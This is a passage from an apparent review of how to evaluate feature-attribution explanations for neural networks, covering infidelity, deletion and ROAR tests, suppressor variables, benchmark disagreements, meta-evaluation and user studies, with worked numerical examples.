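Deletion curves and ROAR use only the order of the features. Yeh and colleagues test the sizes of the scores as well. Their measure, infidelity, compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

INFD(φ) = average over I of (I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is the amount subtracted from each feature, drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. Zero is a perfect score. For f = 3a + 2b + c, the gradient is (3, 2, 1). It correctly predicts that subtracting 1 from both a and b lowers the output by 3 + 2 = 5. An attribution of (1, 2, 3) predicts a fall of 1 + 2 = 3, so its squared error is (5 − 3)² = 4.

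Multiplying the correct scores by ten would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the squared error to 2,025. Infidelity therefore can't directly compare methods whose scores have different units. Yeh and colleagues treat the plain gradient separately from methods that multiply by the input, because only the scores from those methods already express a change in the output.

The choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best. If the perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best possible attribution is the gradient. If it removes one feature at a time, the best one amounts to occlusion, and if it removes groups of features with a particular set of weights, it amounts to the Shapley values. A low infidelity therefore means that the explanation accurately predicts how the model responds to one kind of change. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues remove square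 patches, since the neighbours of a single pixel still contain most of its information. Images with patches removed can still be unfamiliar to the model, as in the deletion test.

### Tests with a known answer

All these tests infer what the model used from how its output changes. Researchers can avoid this inference by building the data or the model so that they know in advance what the model uses.

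Yeh and colleagues put a picture of a bird or a frog in one half of each image and a caption in the other. One model learned to rely on the picture and a second on the caption, which they confirmed by showing each model only one of the halves. Sixteen people then saw the explanations and guessed which half the model used:

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
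| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The first three results are consistent with random guessing. The fourth explanation had a big advantage because the perturbations used to compute it removed exactly one half of the image. It only had to solve the problem that the participants were asked about, so its 88% result is little evidence of how well it would do when nobody knows where to look.

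Other benchmarks paste objects into scenes. Li and colleagues used one called BAM, which combines objects from COCO with photographs of places. For each image, they averaged the attribution over the pasted object's pixels. This average should be higher for a model that depends on the object than for one that doesn't.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arrange four photographs in a mosaic, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. Their precision score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the right photographs:

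precision = tp / (tp + fp)

Here tp is the positive attribution on photographs of the right class, and fp is the positive attribution on the other photographs. If a map puts 60 points of positive attribution on the two right photographs and 20 on the others, its precision is 0.75. A map with the same score everywhere gets 0.5. The test assumes that only photographs of a class contain evidence for it, but a network might treat the grass around a cat as evidence for "dog". Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, where each output of the network can use only one photograph. Any attribution to another photograph is then certainly wrong, but this design still can't show which part of the right photograph mattered.

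Planting a cue in the training data is less certain than restricting the model, because the model may not learn what the researchers intended. When models were trained on data where a feature's effect reversed in a different context, some learned to ignore the feature in that context instead. The correct answer therefore came from each model's predictions on new data, not from how the training data was made.

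### Defining a correct explanation first

People can disagree about the correct explanation even when the model is simple and the data are known. Suppose one sensor measures a lamp plus the light in the room, and a second measures only the room. A model can detect the lamp by subtracting the second reading from the first, f = x₁ − x₂. If the room contributes 5 and the lamp 1, the readings are 6 and 5 and the output is 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 6, so the model uses x₂. But x₂ alone gives no information about whether the lamp is on.

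Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The twelve features without a signal in the ROAR example are suppressors too. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what popular explanation methods do in a similar problem with two features. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score when the noise in the two features was correlated.

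The researcher Stefan Haufe and his colleagues consider such scores highly misleading, because a reader may conclude that the feature is related to the outcome. They also argue more broadly that nobody has formally stated the problem that explanation methods should solve, so there is no standard for calling an explanation correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), from the same group, calls for such a formal statement.

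The argument is right that a definition has to come first, but it doesn't follow that a suppressor should always score zero. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor breaks needs to see x₂ in the explanation, but including a suppressor would mislead a doctor who wants to know which measurements are linked to a disease. A method that includes suppressors can therefore pass a removal test and fail a benchmark that counts them as irrelevant, without any error in either test.

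It is unclear whether results from such simple data carry over to real models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods could not reject suppressors in simulated data, but it says that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. It recommends simulations that resemble the intended application. For example, a hospital could add artificial lesions to real scans. A method that fails this test is a poor choice for the real scans, but even a method that passes may still fail on a disease that looks different.

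### Does stabilizing an explanation make it less faithful?

Smoothing can make an explanation better at predicting large changes and worse at predicting small ones. For the risk score max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is (1, 0), and heavy smoothing turns it into about (0.5, 0.5). Like the Shapley values in the earlier example, the smoothed attribution predicts only about half the effect of a small fall in x₁, while the gradient predicts it correctly. The gradient does worse if the test sets x₁, x₂ or both to zero. It predicts that removing x₁ alone would lower the output by 1.00, but the actual fall is 0.01. Its infidelity over the three changes is 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the smoothed attribution. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between fidelity at one input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood, and not strictly between stability and fidelity.

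Yeh and colleagues prove a condition under which smoothing helps. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the original explanation at nearby inputs

C₁ is small if the model's reaction to the perturbations varies little across the nearby inputs, relative to the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The bound stops being useful once C₁ reaches 0.25, because the denominator becomes zero. So smoothing is safest when the explanation is much more erratic than the model.

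They also measured both properties before and after applying SmoothGrad. Lower is better for both:

| Dataset and explanation | Max-sensitivity before | After | Infidelity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
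| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing never increased infidelity in their experiments, and it cut the plain gradient's infidelity on the handwritten digits by more than half. On ImageNet, it roughly halved the sensitivity but hardly changed the infidelity. The most faithful explanation on ImageNet, which they computed to minimise infidelity, had an infidelity of 0.04 but was also the least stable one they tested there, with a sensitivity of 1.33. Moderate smoothing therefore seems to do little harm to faithfulness by this measure, but the most stable explanation isn't necessarily the most faithful.

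Removal tests give conflicting results for SmoothGrad. Using ROAR, Hooker and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was less accurate than a single map for both the gradient and integrated gradients. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, removing the most important pixels first. The SmoothGrad version came last when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, and first when they were filled using the team's less conspicuous method. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was among the most robust methods but scored worst on faithfulness.

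Part of the conflict may come from a bias toward smooth maps in the tests. Song and colleagues blurred finished attribution maps without using the model again. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its own method did better on ROAR after smoothing.

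The likely reason is that blurred maps remove connected regions, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network. It reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one block, even though the block contains no more information about the model than the scattered pixels do. The same effect could explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tend to remove whole objects.

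Unlike blurring, SmoothGrad runs the model on nearby inputs, so it can add information about how the model behaves there. A useful control would be to blur a plain gradient map until it is as smooth as the SmoothGrad map, then give both the same faithfulness test. If the blurred map scores just as well, the improvement probably comes from the map's smoothness.

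## How far the quantitative metrics can be trusted

Scoring a method on thousands of inputs solves the problem of hand-picked examples. But researchers still choose the metric and its settings, and a convenient choice can make a method look better than it is, so the metrics need testing too.

### Many metrics applied to the same explanations

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers images, 3D medical scans and point clouds, which represent a 3D shape as a set of points. LATEC uses three datasets and three network designs for each type of data. It has 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network, and an average of 50 scores for each combination.

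Suppose that a developer wants to know whether integrated gradients or GradientSHAP is more stable for images. These are their ranks among the 17 methods, along with Grad-CAM's:

| Stability metric | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Max-sensitivity | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Continuity | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Relative input stability | 11 | 1 | 6 |
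| Relative output stability | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Relative representation stability | 12 | 1 | 6 |

The ranking of the methods depends entirely on the metric. The first two metrics use the absolute change in the attributions and the last three use the percentage change, which may explain part of the reversal in the rankings. Averaging the ranks hides this disagreement. For example, integrated gradients has an average rank of 8.3, which suggests a middling method, although it did not rank between second and tenth on any metric. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks alongside the average.

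Faithfulness metrics can disagree just as much. On images, LRP Attention, an explanation method for transformers, ranked first on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics, including ROAD, and last on another.

To find out how often metrics agree, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks were significantly less spread out than random ranks. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and a relative of Grad-CAM, they were in only about 27% of cases, and 10% would pass by chance. For Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP, they were in a large majority of cases. The 27% figure probably understates the agreement, because a test on only 3 to 11 ranks easily misses a real pattern.

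Agreement doesn't prove metrics right, either. LATEC's three complexity metrics, which are supposed to reward concise maps, agreed almost perfectly. They ranked Grad-CAM and attention maps among the more complex, although Klein and colleagues found these maps more localized and less noisy than others. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so they give better scores to a few scattered pixels than to one compact region.

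LATEC's main recommendation is to start with GradientSHAP, which Klein and colleagues call Expected Gradients and describe as consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. Their tables mostly support this for images and scans. For point clouds, GradientSHAP places no better than the middle of the 14 methods, with average ranks of 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for stability.

*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics for different properties, using seven explanation methods and 50 photographs. The local Lipschitz estimate, which measures stability, had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the deletion test, so a method's rank on one gave almost no information about its rank on the other. Similarity to where people look in a photograph had a correlation of −0.86 with one faithfulness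 metric, so the methods whose maps best matched human gaze tended to do worst on that metric. With only seven methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically reliable, so the study could easily miss moderate agreement.

### Scores for maps that explain nothing

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, gave 14 metrics what should be an easy task. They scored nine real methods and three dummies that don't use the model at all: random noise, an edge detector, and a blurry spot in the centre that is the same for every image. The tests used 2,000 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested a constant central spot too, as well as a map that highlights everything except one corner. Several metrics favoured at least one of these:

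| Metric | Dummy that did well |
|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (another name for deletion) | Random noise, on ResNet-50 |
| Selectivity (deletion with patches instead of pixels) | Random noise, on ResNet-50 |
| A monotonicity metric | Central spot, which ranked best or worst depending on the dataset |
| Average drop (loss of class probability when only the highlighted area remains) | Everything except one corner |
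| Local Lipschitz estimate | Edge detector and both constant maps |
| Max-sensitivity | Central spot |
| Weight randomization | Random noise |

The stability scores of the constant maps and the weight-randomization score of random noise are correct. The edge detector arguably should score well on a stability metric, because small amounts of noise hardly move the outlines in a photograph, though Stassin and colleagues count its good Lipschitz score as a flaw. These results rule out using a single property to choose a method.

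The faithfulness results are more worrying. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies badly across the networks and datasets. The central spot might score well because it covers the object in many photographs, but this can't explain the result for random noise. A more likely explanation is that photographs with missing pixels are unlike those the network was trained on, which is the main weakness of deletion tests.

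Xu-Darme and colleagues tried to fix the Lipschitz estimate so that constant maps would no longer win. Their metric, local surrogate stability, treats each explanation as a prediction of the model's output at nearby inputs:

E(x) = f(x₀) + s(x₀) · (x − x₀)

Here s(x₀) is the attribution at x₀. The metric compares what the explanations of two inputs predict at the midpoint between them, then divides the difference by the distance between the inputs.

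In the max example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both predict an output of 0.995 at the midpoint, so the new score is a perfect 0, while the Lipschitz ratio is 100. A constant explanation of (1, 0) has a perfect Lipschitz ratio of 0 but a new score of 0.71. The new metric is fairer to a faithful explanation of an erratic model, but a lender still needs the Lipschitz ratio to check whether the main reason in a letter might flip from one debt to the other.

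### How the settings change a ranking

The colour that replaces removed pixels can decide which explanation wins a deletion test. Suppose that a model computes f = 3a + b for a grey pixel a = 0.5 and a white pixel b = 1. One explanation ranks a first and another ranks b first. A smaller area under the curve is better:

| Replacement colour | Area with a removed first | Area with b removed first | Winner |
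|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2.25 | 2.75 | a first |
| White (1) | 7.25 | 5.75 | b first |

Replacing a with black lowers the output by 1.5, and replacing b with black lowers it by 1. Replacing a with white raises the output, while replacing b with white changes nothing because b is already white.

Stassin and colleagues found the same problem with real networks. They repeated the faithfulness metrics with black, white and two kinds of random replacement. For pixel flipping, some of the rankings had correlations below 0.2 with each other. Selectivity was much less affected, with correlations above 0.85. They recommend testing every method with several replacements.

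Stability metrics depend on how nearby inputs are chosen. When Xu-Darme and colleagues drew these inputs at random, the plain gradient was the most stable real method by their new metric, though several others were close. When they searched for inputs that lowered the class score, integrated gradients ranked first.

### Toolkits, and a test for the metrics themselves

Software toolkits remove one source of variation by giving everyone the same code. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, sorts its metrics into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics, which check formal properties such as completeness. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) count 27 in Quantus. OpenXAI, a toolkit from 2022, has 11 metrics for faithfulness and stability. It also supplies datasets and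 trained models, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

Shared code makes results easier to reproduce, but users still have to decide which metric and replacement colour to use. Stassin and colleagues used Quantus for their metrics, and the rankings still changed with the replacement colour.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed MetaQuantus to test the metrics. Because nobody knows the correct explanation for a large network, MetaQuantus can't check whether a metric is right. It checks how the metric reacts to two kinds of change:

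- **A minor change**, such as noise of up to 0.001 in each pixel, which leaves the predicted class the same. The metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay the same.
- **A disruptive change**, such as heavy noise in the network's weights, which changes the predicted class. The scores should change and get worse.

Each kind of change gives two partial results between 0 and 1, one for the scores and one for the rankings, and the final result is the average of all four. On ImageNet, it was 0.70 for pixel flipping and 0.48 for faithfulness correlation, which compares the attributions of groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. For the two stability metrics, it was 0.61 (max-sensitivity) and 0.62 (local Lipschitz estimate).

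After a minor change, faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank as before only about a third of the time. The experiment compared three methods, so random guessing would do equally well. The metric's ranking for a single image is therefore practically meaningless, though an average over many images could still be reliable.

After a disruptive change to the model's weights, max-sensitivity scores got worse in only 2% of cases. MetaQuantus counts this against the metric, but a damaged network can still have stable explanations, so the metric may have measured stability correctly.

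The scale of the overall score is also misleading. One of its four parts is the average p-value from a test of whether a minor change shifts the scores. If the scores only fluctuate randomly, this average should be about 0.5, not 1, so even an excellent metric would get only about 0.88 overall. In the ImageNet results, 15 of the 20 values for this part lie between 0.45 and 0.59.

### Training an explanation to score well

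Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimize the areas under the insertion and deletion curves directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to draw the heatmaps for a finished model:

1. The second network reads the model's internal activity and gives every pixel a score.
2. The program chooses a random number k, keeps the k pixels with the highest scores and replaces the rest with black, a blurred copy or noise.
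3. It runs the original model on the result and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

Repeating this for many values of k raises the whole insertion curve. After training, a new map takes only one pass through the two networks. Møller and colleagues trained the method on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 1,000 others, using four image networks. These are some of their results:

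| Measure | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area minus deletion area (higher is better) | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.374 |
| Share of pixels removed before the class changes, ResNet-50 (lower is better) | 0.168 | 0.242 | 0.313 |
| The same for ConvNeXt | 0.212 | 0.438 | 0.532 |
| Average sensitivity to noise (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.362 | 1.298 |

Ra-NEM had the highest average faithfulness of the nine methods and did best on three of the four networks. On VGG-16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, so even direct optimization doesn't guarantee the best score. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because the method predicts a map instead of testing the model again for each image, and sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

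A separate table for ResNet-50 makes the lead look larger, with 0.607 for Ra-NEM and 0.374 for integrated gradients, but it probably compares Ra-NEM's score on that one network with other methods' averages over all four. The figures for integrated gradients and two other methods are identical to those averages.

The results show that Ra-NEM is good at finding pixels that preserve the prediction when the rest are removed. That can be useful to someone who wants to know how little of a photograph is enough for the model to make the same prediction. The results are much weaker evidence that Ra-NEM's maps are better explanations in general. The second measure in the table is calculated differently, but it uses black replacement, which was also used in Ra-NEM's training. When pixels are blurred instead, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE on ConvNeXt shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06.

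The low sensitivity to noise is more independent evidence, since the training didn't optimize for it. The maps also changed almost completely when the researchers randomized the explained network's weights. But a trained map might raise the class probability partly through the shape of the area it keeps, much as the shape of a removed area can reveal the class in ROAR. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method optimizes it. Ra-NEM could be tested more convincingly on images where the decisive feature was deliberately inserted, and with a replacement for removed areas that it never saw in training.

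### Do better scores help people?

In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between automatic scores for heatmaps and how well people classified images with the help of AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that participants often succeeded even when the heatmap located the object poorly. The participants may have recognized the pictures on their own, in which case the quality of the heatmap could hardly have affected their performance.

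In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked people about the model instead. They analysed answers from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with their maps, estimated how often ResNet-50 classifies that kind of object correctly, and then judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

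| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method did best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM helped people most with the first task, although guided backpropagation scored best on more metrics. On the second task, only Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was statistically significant. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. Perhaps none of the maps helped much with single photographs. ResNet-50 is right about three quarters of the time on ImageNet, so if these photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

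Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates for objects whose maps had better scores. Of the 12 statistically significant links they found, only five went in the expected direction. However, they probably interpreted one metric backwards. They treat low sparseness as concise, but the Quantus version of the metric uses the Gini index, which rises as the attribution concentrates on fewer pixels. If this is corrected, guided backpropagation scores best on five metrics, and seven of the 12 links go in the expected direction.

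Surprisingly, people in the Grad-CAM and LIME groups made better estimates when the maps were more sensitive to noise. However, everyone saw the same 12 kinds of object, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between objects. A few objects that were easy to judge and happened to have unstable maps could have produced this result.

Baer and colleagues directly controlled how correct the explanations were. They generated curves with many random ups and downs and added to each one a peak or valley that decided the class. A heatmap marked where this feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. To make an explanation less correct, they moved the marked region sideways so that it only partly covered the feature. They used no real AI model, so they knew exactly how correct every explanation was.

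The experiment had 200 participants, each assigned to one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the supposed AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
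| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues interpret the small difference between 70% and 55% as a sign of a threshold, below which further errors hardly matter. But accuracy at 70% was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

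Even when the explanations were 100% correct, some participants reached high accuracy while others stayed near chance, and most couldn't describe the rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only at this level of correctness, so asking users whether an explanation is good wouldn't have revealed the faulty ones.

This experiment is stronger evidence that correctness matters than the earlier studies were, because only the correctness of the heatmaps changed. It doesn't show that a slightly better deletion or ROAD score would help anyone, since those metrics measure correctness only indirectly. Real explanations also contain errors other than marking a region slightly too far to one side.

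### What to report with a score

Dembinsky and colleagues propose a framework, VXAI, that sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. It classifies each group by the property its metrics measure, the type of explanation they suit and how much they interfere with the model or data. Some metrics use only the explanation, while others require changing the input, retraining the model or having data with a known answer. A hospital that has bought a finished model can use the framework to find metrics that don't require changing the model.

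Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, so a result means little without a comparison. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with naive or random baselines. A random map is a useful baseline for faithfulness, and a method that can't beat it on a given metric can't be called faithful by that metric. A constant map is useful when testing stability because it scores perfectly without being faithful, which shows why faithfulness should be checked as well.

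Researchers should also report how much the result varies between inputs. Suppose two methods differ by 0.03 in average deletion score on the same 50 images, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across images. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so either method could be better. With 500 images, it narrows to between 0.02 and 0.04.

Testing on more images can't remove the variation between retrained networks. If the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.04 across random seeds, the result for a single network could easily be off by 0.08. To make a claim about the method in general, researchers therefore have to retrain the network several times and repeat the comparison.
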